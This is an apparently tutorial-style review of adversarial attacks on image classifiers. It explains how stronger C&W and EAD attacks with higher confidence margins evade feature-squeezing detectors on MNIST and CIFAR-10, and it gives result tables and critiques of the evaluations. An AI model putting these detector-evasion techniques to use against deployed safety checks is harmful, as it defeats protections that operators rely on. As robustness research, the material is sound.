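# Testing input-transformation defences and adversarial-example detectors at maximal attack strength

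## Adversarial examples, transformation defences and what attack strength means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person would not. The standard examples are images. A network that recognised an ostrich might label the same picture a vacuum after a change to the pixels too faint to notice. Some defences try to remove whatever the attacker added by altering every image before the network classifies it. They reduce the number of colours, smooth, compress or denoise the image. Others run the network on the image before and after such an alteration and treat a large disagreement between the two predictions as a sign of attack. Many of these defences did well in their designers' tests but badly in later ones, because the designers' attacks were too weak or not tuned to the defence.

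*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) proposes that researchers validate a defence at the greatest attack strength at which the altered image still looks like the original. This rule is hard to apply because "strength" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a defence can withstand an attack that is strong in one sense but fail against one that is strong in another.

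### Definitions and norms

A classifier g takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a label. Suppose it labels x correctly. An adversarial example x′ then has to meet two conditions, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, write as follows for a targeted attack, where the attacker picks the wrong label t in advance:

g(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the condition on the label becomes g(x′) ≠ g(x). Δ is a distance between the two images, and ε, the distortion budget, is the largest distance the attacker may use. Both stand in for a human observer's judgement, which is hard to put into a formula.

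Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore concludes that succeeding with a targeted attack is stronger evidence that an attack works, while withstanding untargeted attacks is stronger evidence that a defence works. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may succeed just by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman.

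Δ is nearly always one of four norms of the change z = x′ − x. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length (square every change, add, take the square root), and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Here are two changes to a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, the format of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
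| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: one pixel up by 0.3, another down by 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B: 100 pixels by 0.05 each | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A and B are the same size in L2. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows B but forbids A, while an L1 budget of 1 allows A but forbids B. No known norm tracks human perception well. Carlini and Wagner (2016) make this point in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and decline to choose a best norm.

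### How the attacks work

Training a network means computing how the loss, a measure of its error, changes with each of its weights. An attacker holds the weights still and computes how the loss changes with each pixel instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. FGSM brightens or darkens every pixel by ε, whichever raises the loss. The targeted version uses the loss for the target label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM is fast but often fails. When Carlini and Wagner tested it with randomly chosen target labels, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images and 51% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, even though they searched for the best ε for each image.

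The iterated form, I-FGSM (also called the basic iterative method), takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result so that every pixel stays within ε of its original value. In the same comparison, it succeeded every time on both datasets. Xu and colleagues describe projected gradient descent (PGD) as I-FGSM started from a random point. Sharma and Chen ran I-FGSM with ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel could change by the full ε only if its gradient kept the same sign at all ten steps.

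FGSM and its descendants fix a budget and push the loss as far as the budget allows. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack fixes the outcome and minimises the change that produces it. In its L2 form it solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z stands for the logits, the raw scores that the softmax, the network's final step, turns into probabilities. The difference inside f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. While another class scores higher than the target, f is positive and gradient descent reduces the difference. Once the target scores highest, f is negative and keeps falling until the target's lead reaches κ, the confidence margin, after which f is constant. The optimiser can then improve only the distance term, so it shrinks the change to the input as far as it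 can while keeping the margin.

Suppose the target's logit is 5.0 and the runner-up's 4.9. With κ = 0 the attack has no reason to widen the lead. With κ = 10 it goes on until the lead is 10, at which point the softmax gives the target odds of about 22,000 to 1 over the runner-up. (Sharma and Chen describe κ in words as a margin between predicted probabilities, but their formula applies it to logits. A gap between probabilities could never exceed 1.)

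The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to staying close to the original image. If c is too small, the label does not change, and if it is too large, the image changes more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner find the smallest workable value by binary search. They tried seven versions of f, and the best one produced adversarial examples about three times closer to the original than the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy changes much less evenly than logits do. Its gradient averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single c suited the whole path between them.

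The elastic-net attack, EAD, adds an L1 term. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, a group that includes both authors of the 2018 proposal, solve

minimise c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every pixel of x between 0 and 1

where x₀ is now the original image, x the adversarial one, and f the same hinge loss with the same κ. Setting β = 0 gives back the C&W attack. The L1 term has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly, so EAD follows each gradient step with a shrinking step. If a pixel now differs from its original value by β or less, the algorithm resets it to the original; if it differs by more, the algorithm pulls it back by β. With β = 0.01, a change of 0.008 disappears and a change of 0.05 becomes 0.04. What remains is a sparser change, with larger alterations to fewer pixels.

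Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 MNIST images, each towards a random wrong label. All three attacks below succeeded on every image, with these average distortions:

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated gradient sign (L∞) | 71.39 | 3.472 | 0.227 |
| C&W (L2) | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| EAD, keeping the result with least L1 | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |

Each attack has the smallest distortion in the norm it was designed for. EAD has the largest L∞ distortion of the three, but less than a fifth of the iterated attack's L1 distortion. Chen and colleagues conclude that L2 and L∞ alone are not enough to judge a network's robustness.

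### Correcting an input and detecting an attack

A correcting defence puts a transformation T in front of the classifier g and returns the label g(T(x)). It is evaluated by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and, if the score exceeds a threshold, rejects the input without returning a label.

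Feature squeezing, the defence that Sharma and Chen attacked, scores an image by the L1 distance between the network's probabilities before and after a transformation. If the probabilities for three classes are (0.9, 0.1, 0) before and (0.2, 0.8, 0) after, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. The detector rejects an image if its score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate images that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that no more than 5% of legitimate images would exceed.

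A detection rate should be reported with its false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested two detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that catching 70% of adversarial examples meant rejecting 40% of legitimate images. An attacker facing a detector must both cause a misclassification and avoid detection, so the attack success rate counts only images that do both.

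### Four meanings of strength

Xu and colleagues call ε the strength of the adversary, while Carlini and Wagner use "strength" for κ. Sharma and Chen use it for both, raising κ in C&W and EAD and ε in I-FGSM. Knowledge of the defence can also make an attack stronger, as can computation, meaning more iterations, more restarts or a better optimiser. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) divides an attacker's capability into knowledge, constraints such as the perturbation budget, and computational effort, with no separate category for κ.

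The distortion budget and the confidence margin κ are easy to confuse because they tend to rise together. A budget limits the distortion in advance. With κ, the attacker sets the required margin and accepts whatever distortion is needed to reach it. Sharma and Chen acknowledge that a larger κ reduces visual quality. A result at κ = 40 is therefore hard to interpret without the resulting distortion or the image itself.

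The margin matters so much for transformation defences because a minimal attack leaves the image close to the decision boundary, the surface on which the two leading classes tie. At κ = 0, the attack's objective does not reward moving the image further past the boundary once the label has flipped. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes the default C&W attack in these terms. Smoothing or compressing the image perturbs it slightly, and according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), any further slight perturbation may undo the misclassification.

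Suppose the wrong class in a two-class classifier leads by 0.1 logits, and smoothing reduces that lead by 2. The right class then leads by 1.9, so a defence that aims to correct the label succeeds, and a detector that compares the predictions before and after smoothing measures a distance of about 0.8. If the attacker had required a lead of 10 logits (κ = 10), a lead of 8 would have remained after smoothing. Both predictions would then give the same wrong label, and the distance would be below 0.001. This example assumes that smoothing reduces large and small leads by the same amount, which may not be true of a real transformation and has to be tested.

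The best early evidence for the effect comes from transfer attacks, which craft examples on one network and try them on another with a slightly different boundary. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data. The share of examples that fooled the second network rose steadily from κ = 0 and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on another network's probabilities, the attack needed κ = 40.

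Chen and colleagues repeated the distillation test and got a lower success rate with C&W, at most about 88%, against nearly 99% for EAD at κ = 50. The iterated gradient attack, which has no κ, stayed under 2%. They also found that too large a κ can lower the success rate, because the optimiser may fail to find any image with the required margin. An evaluator therefore has to try a range of margins, because a single very high setting can make a defence look better than it is.

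### What the attacker knows

How much the attacker knows about the defence is separate from the attack's settings. In a static attack, the attacker targets the bare classifier, often with full access to its weights, and ignores the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017) call this a zero-knowledge adversary. The term is ambiguous, because Biggio and Roli (2017) use it in *Wild Patterns* for an attacker with no inside access to the classifier. A grey-box attacker knows what kind of system is in place but lacks its weights or training data. This attacker typically trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that, hoping the resulting adversarial examples will also fool the real system. A white-box adaptive attacker knows the classifier and the defence completely and designs the attack against both.

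Sharma and Chen used static attacks. They generated adversarial images against the undefended networks at increasing κ and ε, then passed the images to the detector.

An attack that takes a defence into account can succeed with little extra distortion. Grosse and colleagues retrained a network with an extra class for adversarial examples, and on MNIST it caught 98.5% of static C&W examples. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the retrained network, so the optimiser also had to avoid the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

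Security researchers have long held to Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 text on ciphers, that a system should be safe even if the enemy knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes this the guiding rule for defences and assumes that the attacker knows their inner workings completely. A defence may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. Attackers counter such defences by averaging gradients over many draws (Expectation over Transformation, or EOT). When a transformation has no usable gradient, they substitute a differentiable approximation on the backward pass (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA).

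White-box access should never make an attacker worse off, because the attacker can ignore what it reveals. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, Athalye and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which the defence degrades the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples.

### Computation and broken gradients

The amount of computation used for attacks varies widely in this literature, sometimes within one paper. Sharma and Chen ran EAD and C&W for nine binary-search rounds of 1,000 iterations on each image, and I-FGSM for ten steps. Athalye and colleagues ran their attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. Users set the amount of computation separately from the margin. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, lists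 the C&W attack's confidence alongside its step size, number of search rounds and iterations per round.

More iterations do not help if the gradient is useless. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced part of this drop to rounding. A network distilled in the recommended way had logits roughly 100 times larger than usual, so the softmax gave probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient was often exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM with a zero gradient changes no pixels, whatever ε is. The C&W attack, which works on logits, succeeded on every image and needed only slightly more L2 distortion than on an ordinary network.

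Athalye and colleagues check whether an attack is working by varying its distortion budget. A larger budget should bring more successes, and an unlimited budget should bring 100% success, since an attacker who may change anything can always produce a misclassified image. If success levels off below 100%, the attack is failing, and the result is not evidence that the defence works.

### Performance plotted against rising strength

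Testing across a range of attack strengths began before the work on deep networks. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, then increased the capability step by step.

One of their examples was a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word in an email. The attacker knew the weights and could insert or disguise up to n words. The best attack on such a filter is easy to compute. The attacker goes through the words from the largest weight down and makes every change that helps until n changes are used up. The researchers trained eight filters, using two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes each, on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the eight filters had almost the same score. The scores diverged as n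 rose, and each fell to zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words. One filter, a logistic regression with 20,000 words, stayed ahead at every n, although a test at n = 0 would have given a designer no reason to choose it.

Biggio and Roli call such a plot a security evaluation curve, and they use it to argue that adversarial examples need not be minimally perturbed. Researchers originally looked for minimal perturbations to measure how sensitive networks are, and the smallest change that flips a label is the right measure of that. But an attacker who can perturb an input up to a given distance has no reason to stop as soon as the label flips. Biggio and Roli therefore fix the distance, maximise the wrong class's lead within it, and repeat for larger distances. C&W at high κ instead fixes the lead and minimises the distance.

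Their example includes a detector that fails as attack strength increases. They attacked the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which used features from a deep network to sort objects into 28 classes. One version of the system rejected inputs whose features lay far from all the training examples, but this helped only against small perturbations. Larger perturbations made the attacked image's features indistinguishable from those of the target class, so the detector could no longer detect the attack, even though the image still looked nothing like the target object.

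Biggio and Roli say that a curve shows the designer the most that accuracy can drop for perturbations up to a given size. That holds for the spam filter, where the attack is provably the best one available. For a deep network it holds only if the attack finds the worst case, and gradient descent may not find it. Biggio and Roli give a warning example from 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on 0.025% of samples, and credited the detector's nonlinearity. But their strategy was suited to linear classifiers, and a gradient attack designed for nonlinear ones later evaded detectors of that type.

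Sharma and Chen's rule picks out one point on such a curve, the largest distortion at which a person would still give the image its original label. Its position depends on what counts as looking the same. The rule sets only the distortion, whether the tester controls it through ε or κ. How far the curve has fallen at that point also depends on the attacker's knowledge and computation, which the rule does not specify.

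## Feature squeezing against stronger settings of known attacks

A standard colour image allows each pixel about 16 million values, far more than a person or a network needs to recognise its subject. Xu and colleagues argued that this surplus gives attackers more ways to construct adversarial examples, and they designed feature squeezing to reduce it. The method maps many slightly different images onto one, so a small adversarial change may vanish while the subject stays recognisable. Squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged, so a defender can add it to an existing network without retraining.

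### How the squeezers alter an image

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to a coarser scale. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, the defender multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. At 5 bits the multiplier is 31, and a change from 0.38 to 0.40 disappears because both values become 12/31, or about 0.387. A change from 0.40 to 0.41 grows because 0.41 becomes 13/31, or about 0.419. Rounding therefore erases many small changes but enlarges the few that cross a rounding boundary.

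On MNIST, feature squeezing needs only one bit per pixel. Every pixel becomes black or white, with a threshold of 0.5, so a change of 0.3 cannot affect the result for any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. The network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Xu and colleagues mostly used a 2 × 2 window and took the greater of the two middle values, so one white pixel among three black ones disappears, but two white pixels out of four make the result white. The filter works well against the isolated specks that attacks changing only a few pixels tend to leave. It also reduces accuracy more than rounding does. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.84% to 89.29%.

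Non-local smoothing searches a larger area for patches similar to a given patch, then replaces that patch with their weighted average. If the noise averages zero, this cancels it out while preserving the edges of objects. The CIFAR-10 detector's version compared 3 × 3 patches within a 13 × 13 area.

Xu and colleagues advised against relying only on the network's prediction for the squeezed image, because an attacker could exploit the squeezer. Against the 1-bit filter, an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see plain grey, but the filter would turn the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. A detector that also uses the network's prediction for the grey image can easily detect this attack.

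### The score and its threshold

Let p(x) be the network's list of class probabilities for an image x, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the squeezers. The joint detector computes

score(x) = max over j of ‖p(x) − p(sⱼ(x))‖₁

Xu and colleagues took the maximum because they expected different squeezers to work against different attacks, and because a defender does not know which attack will come. The MNIST detector combined the 1-bit filter with 2 × 2 median smoothing. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors combined 5-bit rounding, 2 × 2 median smoothing and non-local smoothing.

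They set the threshold using half of their legitimate images and no adversarial examples, aiming to keep false positives within the 5% limit. The thresholds were 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet, out of a possible 2. The MNIST threshold is so much lower because squeezing hardly disturbs the network's predictions on digits but disturbs many of its predictions on colour photographs.

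The high threshold on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the median filter. When each squeezer is used alone, the threshold is 1.1296 for the median filter, 0.3301 for 5-bit rounding and 0.2910 for non-local smoothing. In the joint detector, each of the two milder squeezers must therefore produce more than three times as much disagreement to raise an alarm as it would alone. Xu and colleagues kept one threshold for simplicity but expected separate ones to work better.

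### Detection of static attacks

Xu and colleagues took the first 100 images in each dataset that the network classified correctly and attacked them in eleven ways. Three attacks were untargeted: FGSM, I-FGSM and DeepFool, which treats the network as roughly linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The other eight were targeted and came from four methods, each aimed once at the next class in the list and once at the class with the lowest predicted probability. Three were versions of C&W for different norms, and the fourth was JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels one after another. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because its images were unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed too much memory.

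The table gives the share of examples that fooled the bare network but not the joint detector. In cells with two figures, the first is for the next class and the second is for the least likely class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| I-FGSM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| C&W, L∞ | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
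| C&W, L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| C&W, L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | – |
| All attacks | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| False positives | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

The false positive rates were measured on legitimate images not used to set the threshold, which is why the ImageNet rate could exceed the 5% target.

FGSM and I-FGSM, the two oldest and crudest attacks, did best against the detectors for colour images. Xu and colleagues called this surprising and suspected that these attacks make larger changes than the C&W attacks, while their squeezers suit small ones. Their measurements support this for FGSM, whose average L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.863, against 0.446 for the L∞ version of C&W aimed at the next class, but not for I-FGSM, which changed images less than that C&W attack in both L2 (0.368) and L∞ (0.008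 against 0.012). DeepFool, which is untargeted like FGSM and I-FGSM, had the smallest L2 distortion of all eleven attacks and still got past the detector more often than any targeted attack.

### Raising κ and ε

In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the C&W attacks at their default settings and found that a single 2 × 2 median filter cut the success rate of the targeted versions from nearly 100% to below 6%. They remarked that such a simple defence works partly because the attacks change their inputs as little as possible. To test the joint detector, they tuned the attacks to produce more confident errors, since the detector would easily reject low-confidence ones. For C&W, this meant setting κ = 10.

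Osadchy and colleagues had independently proposed binary and median filters, and had suggested attacking them by increasing the perturbation. Xu and colleagues objected that this may leave an image nobody can recognise. They did, however, vary ε when they tested the 1-bit filter as a correcting defence on MNIST, and it still gave 87.60% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.4.

Sharma and Chen tested the joint detectors for MNIST and CIFAR-10 against stronger attack settings than Xu and colleagues had used, keeping the same trained networks and thresholds. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset. For C&W and EAD, they raised κ from 10 to 40 on MNIST and to 70 on CIFAR-10. For I-FGSM, they raised ε from 0.3 to as much as 1.0 on MNIST and from 0.008 to as much as 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They reported the lowest ε that gave the highest success rate.

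Here are the results on MNIST. The distortions are averages for the untargeted attack.

| Attack | κ | Untargeted success | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Success, next class | Success, least likely class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C&W | 10 | 0% | 21.05 | 1.962 | 0.568 | 0% | 0% |
| C&W | 20 | 15% | 27.21 | 2.472 | 0.665 | 10% | 24% |
| C&W | 30 | 64% | 34.30 | 3.019 | 0.754 | 67% | 91% |
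| C&W | 40 | 87% | 42.04 | 3.590 | 0.831 | 97% | 100% |
| EAD | 10 | 24% | 11.44 | 2.286 | 0.879 | 7% | 7% |
| EAD | 20 | 80% | 15.26 | 2.766 | 0.921 | 65% | 78% |
| EAD | 30 | 95% | 20.17 | 3.264 | 0.957 | 97% | 93% |
| EAD | 40 | 97% | 26.50 | 3.803 | 0.972 | 100% | 100% |
| I-FGSM | – | 100% | 196.0 | 10.17 | 0.900 | 78% | 67% |

And on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | κ | Untargeted success | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Success, next class | Success, least likely class |
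| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C&W | 10 | 32% | 10.51 | 0.274 | 0.033 | 0% | 0% |
| C&W | 30 | 78% | 28.80 | 0.712 | 0.073 | 51% | 6% |
| C&W | 50 | 96% | 59.32 | 1.416 | 0.130 | 98% | 94% |
| C&W | 70 | 100% | 120.2 | 2.827 | 0.243 | 100% | 100% |
| EAD | 10 | 46% | 6.371 | 0.379 | 0.079 | 10% | 0% |
| EAD | 30 | 78% | 18.94 | 0.876 | 0.146 | 51% | 23% |
| EAD | 50 | 94% | 42.36 | 1.550 | 0.206 | 96% | 90% |
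| EAD | 70 | 100% | 83.14 | 2.670 | 0.317 | 100% | 100% |
| I-FGSM | – | 100% | 81.18 | 1.833 | 0.070 | 100% | 100% |

The targeted C&W results at κ = 10 agree with those of Xu and colleagues, whose detectors caught every such example on both datasets. At κ = 40 on MNIST and κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, the same detectors missed 87% to 100% of the C&W examples.

The static tests by Xu and colleagues included C&W only in targeted form. On CIFAR-10, at the same κ = 10, the untargeted form got past the detector on 32% of images, while both targeted forms failed on every image. Testing the untargeted form, which is an easier attack, would have revealed the weakness without any increase in κ.

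### Why a larger margin survives squeezing

A larger version of the earlier two-class toy example uses the detectors' actual thresholds. In this version, squeezing always lowers the wrong class's lead by 15 logits. The two classes' probabilities add up to 1, so the score is twice the change in the wrong class's probability.

| κ | Lead after squeezing | Score | At the MNIST threshold (0.0029) | At the CIFAR-10 threshold (1.1402) |
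| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −5 | 1.99 | flagged | flagged |
| 20 | 5 | 0.013 | flagged | passes |
| 30 | 15 | 0.0000006 | passes | passes |

At κ = 10, the network assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong class before squeezing and to the right class afterwards, so the score is close to its maximum. At κ = 30, squeezing reduces the wrong class's logit lead from 30 to 15, but the softmax gives nearly the same probabilities for both leads. The detector compares probabilities, so it does not pick up the drop.

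The middle row shows how much the required lead depends on the threshold. After squeezing, the wrong class must still lead by about 6.5 logits under the MNIST threshold, but it does not have to lead at all under the CIFAR-10 threshold. If the network gave the wrong class a probability near 1 before squeezing, the image can pass the detector even when squeezing lowers that probability to 0.43 and changes the predicted class.

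A fixed loss of 15 is unrealistic, because a larger κ needs a larger perturbation and squeezing may remove more of it. Suppose instead that squeezing undoes a fixed share r of whatever the attack achieved. If the right class led by m on the original image, the attack has moved the wrong class's lead from −m to κ, a shift of m + κ. After squeezing, the lead is

κ − r(m + κ) = (1 − r)κ − rm

For any r below 1, this becomes positive once κ is large enough. With r = 0.6 and m = 15, squeezing again removes 15 logits at κ = 10, and the image fails. At κ = 30 it removes 27 and leaves a lead of 3, enough for the CIFAR-10 threshold but not the MNIST one. At κ = 40 it leaves a lead of 7, enough for both. Carlini and Wagner give some support for treating the effect as proportional, since they found that the target's logit rises almost linearly between an original image and its adversarial version.

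The formula may also explain why untargeted attacks did well on CIFAR-10. An untargeted attack can use the closest wrong class, where m is small. With m = 5 and κ = 10, the image keeps a lead of 1 after squeezing and passes the CIFAR-10 threshold, while an attack on a distant class with m = 15 fails.

The MNIST results do not follow this pattern. At κ = 30, C&W succeeded on 64% of images when untargeted and on 91% when it aimed at the least likely class. This may be because the 1-bit filter removes a pixel's change completely if the pixel stays on the same side of 0.5, but enlarges it to the full distance between black and white if the pixel crosses. Attacks aimed at the least likely class made larger changes (an average L∞ of 0.888, against 0.754 untargeted), so more of their pixels may have crossed.

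### Why EAD does better at low κ

The same cut at 0.5 probably explains much of EAD's advantage on MNIST, where it got 24% of its untargeted examples past the detector at κ = 10 and C&W got none. C&W penalises the square of each change, so it favours many small changes over a few large ones. At κ = 10 its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.568, barely enough to turn a black pixel white, so most of its other changes must have been too small to survive rounding. EAD's largest change averaged 0.879, although its total change was about half as big. EAD's shrinking step removes the smallest changes, which the filter would have erased anyway, and its L1 penalty favours a few large changes, which the filter enlarges.

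Median smoothing can remove sparse changes such as single white specks, but short strokes can survive it because two white pixels in a 2 × 2 window are enough to make the output white. This explanation of EAD's lead is a conjecture, since Sharma and Chen attribute the lead to EAD's smaller L1 distortion and did not test the two squeezers separately.

EAD also outperformed C&W against a defence other than feature squeezing. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) tested both attacks on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks. At κ = 10, targeted EAD examples made on other networks succeeded 27.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% for C&W examples.

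On CIFAR-10, EAD's lead over C&W was smaller and disappeared as κ increased. EAD was ahead at κ = 10, level in two of the three modes at κ = 30, and behind by two to four images in all three at κ = 50. Sharma and Chen's statement that EAD did better in all cases is therefore too strong.

### Sample size and visible distortion

A hundred images per dataset is a small sample, but large enough for the main result. With 87 successes out of 100, the true rate is likely between about 79% and 92%. With no successes, it is unlikely to exceed 4%. Chance cannot explain the rise between κ = 10 and κ = 40, though it could easily explain the gap between C&W and EAD at κ = 50. Sharma and Chen do not mention excluding images that the network misclassified before any attack. On CIFAR-10, about five in a hundred images would fall in this group, and including them could inflate the untargeted figures slightly.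 They tested one network per dataset and did not test the ImageNet detector.

Sharma and Chen describe their distortion figures as averages over successful examples, yet they list distortions for rows with a success rate of 0%. The averages must therefore cover all examples that fooled the undefended network, including those the detector caught. In a row such as EAD at κ = 10 on MNIST, the 24% that evaded the detector may have been more distorted than the average.

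The evidence is weakest on whether the images still looked like the originals. Sharma and Chen judged this themselves from printed samples, without a panel of viewers or a numerical limit. Their EAD samples go up to κ = 30 on MNIST and κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, where untargeted attacks beat the detector 95% and 94% of the time. They show no samples at κ = 40 or κ = 70, and none for C&W. They describe the distortion as minimal in the untargeted case and more apparent in the targeted one. Xu and colleagues would not have accepted the MNIST images, because they considered 0.3 a reasonable limit on the change to any pixel, and every row of the MNIST table exceeds it.

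Dividing the L1 distortion by the number of values in an image gives a rough measure of the average change per value. EAD at κ = 30 changed the average MNIST pixel by 0.026, and at κ = 50 it changed the average colour value on CIFAR-10 by 0.014, or three to four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. I-FGSM changed the average MNIST pixel by 0.25. Sharma and Chen admit that those images are clearly distorted, so I-FGSM's 100% success on MNIST does not count under their own rule.

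The targeted I-FGSM results on MNIST stopped at 78% and 67% even though ε went up to 1.0, which allows an attacker to replace the image with a real picture of the target digit. Under Athalye and colleagues' check, this plateau means the attack is failing. Ten steps of I-FGSM are a weak search, and these two figures provide little evidence about the detector.

Targeted I-FGSM reached 100% success on CIFAR-10, but it changed some colour values by about 0.3, or 76 steps out of 255. The sample images for I-FGSM show only untargeted attacks, and it would be hard to call a change of that size minimal without seeing it. The finding does not depend on the I-FGSM result, because C&W at κ = 50 succeeded on 98% of images when aimed at the next class, with an L∞ distortion of 0.169 and well under half the L2 distortion of I-FGSM.

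### The recommendation and what the attacks left out

Sharma and Chen's rule is to test "using the maximal adversary strength where examples remain visually similar to the inputs". Carlini and Wagner gave related advice in 2016, asking anyone proposing a defence to craft high-confidence examples on an undefended network and show that they do not transfer to the defended one. Sharma and Chen in effect ran that test on feature squeezing, with the squeezed image taking the place of a second network. They also specified how strong the attack should be, setting the limit by how the image looks instead of by a value of κ or ε.

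The attacks were static, so the optimiser did not follow the detector's gradient, unlike in an attack that He and colleagues had already built against an earlier version of the detector. An attacker who did not know about feature squeezing but used κ = 40 would have beaten the MNIST detector 87% of the time. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on what a better-informed attacker could achieve at the same distortion.

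Defences of this type continued to do well against attackers who did not know about them. In a 2017 competition where attackers knew neither the network nor the defence, an entry that combined a 2 × 2 median filter with several networks came fourth. Xu and colleagues noted in their 2018 conference slides that none of the top four entries was robust to an adaptive attacker, but they still held that feature squeezing gives the defender an advantage over such an attacker.

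In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) tried to strengthen squeezing by first adding a random amount between −δ and δ to every pixel. They tested this as a correcting defence on the same networks and against the same eleven attacks. On ImageNet, with δ = 0.1 and median smoothing, the network classified 53% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 22% and 33% for Xu and colleagues' two median filters alone. Against the L2 version of C&W, it classified 70% correctly, compared with 77% to 84% for the plain filters. Noise therefore helped most against the attack that plain squeezing had handled worst, and reduced accuracy somewhat against the attack that makes the smallest changes.

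An attacker who knew about the noise could defeat the defence. Sharad and colleagues did so using BPDA for the squeezer and EOT for the noise. More noise forced these attacks to run for more iterations or make larger changes. The researchers concluded that randomised squeezing might still be useful where something else limits the attacker's time or distortion.

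## Feature squeezing against attacks built for it

Sharma and Chen's attacks did not take the detector into account. An attacker who knows about it can build its score into the attack, so that the optimiser lowers the score while searching for a misclassification. In May 2017 Xu and colleagues left such attacks to future research, remarking that adapting to their detector "appears to be non-trivial". He, Wei and colleagues adapted an attack to it soon afterwards in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). They wanted to know whether several weak defences combine into a strong one, and feature squeezing was a good test case because it pairs squeezers that work against different kinds of change.

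### Attacks on one squeezer at a time

He et al. took 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and discarded those the network already misclassified. They attacked the rest with an untargeted version of C&W.

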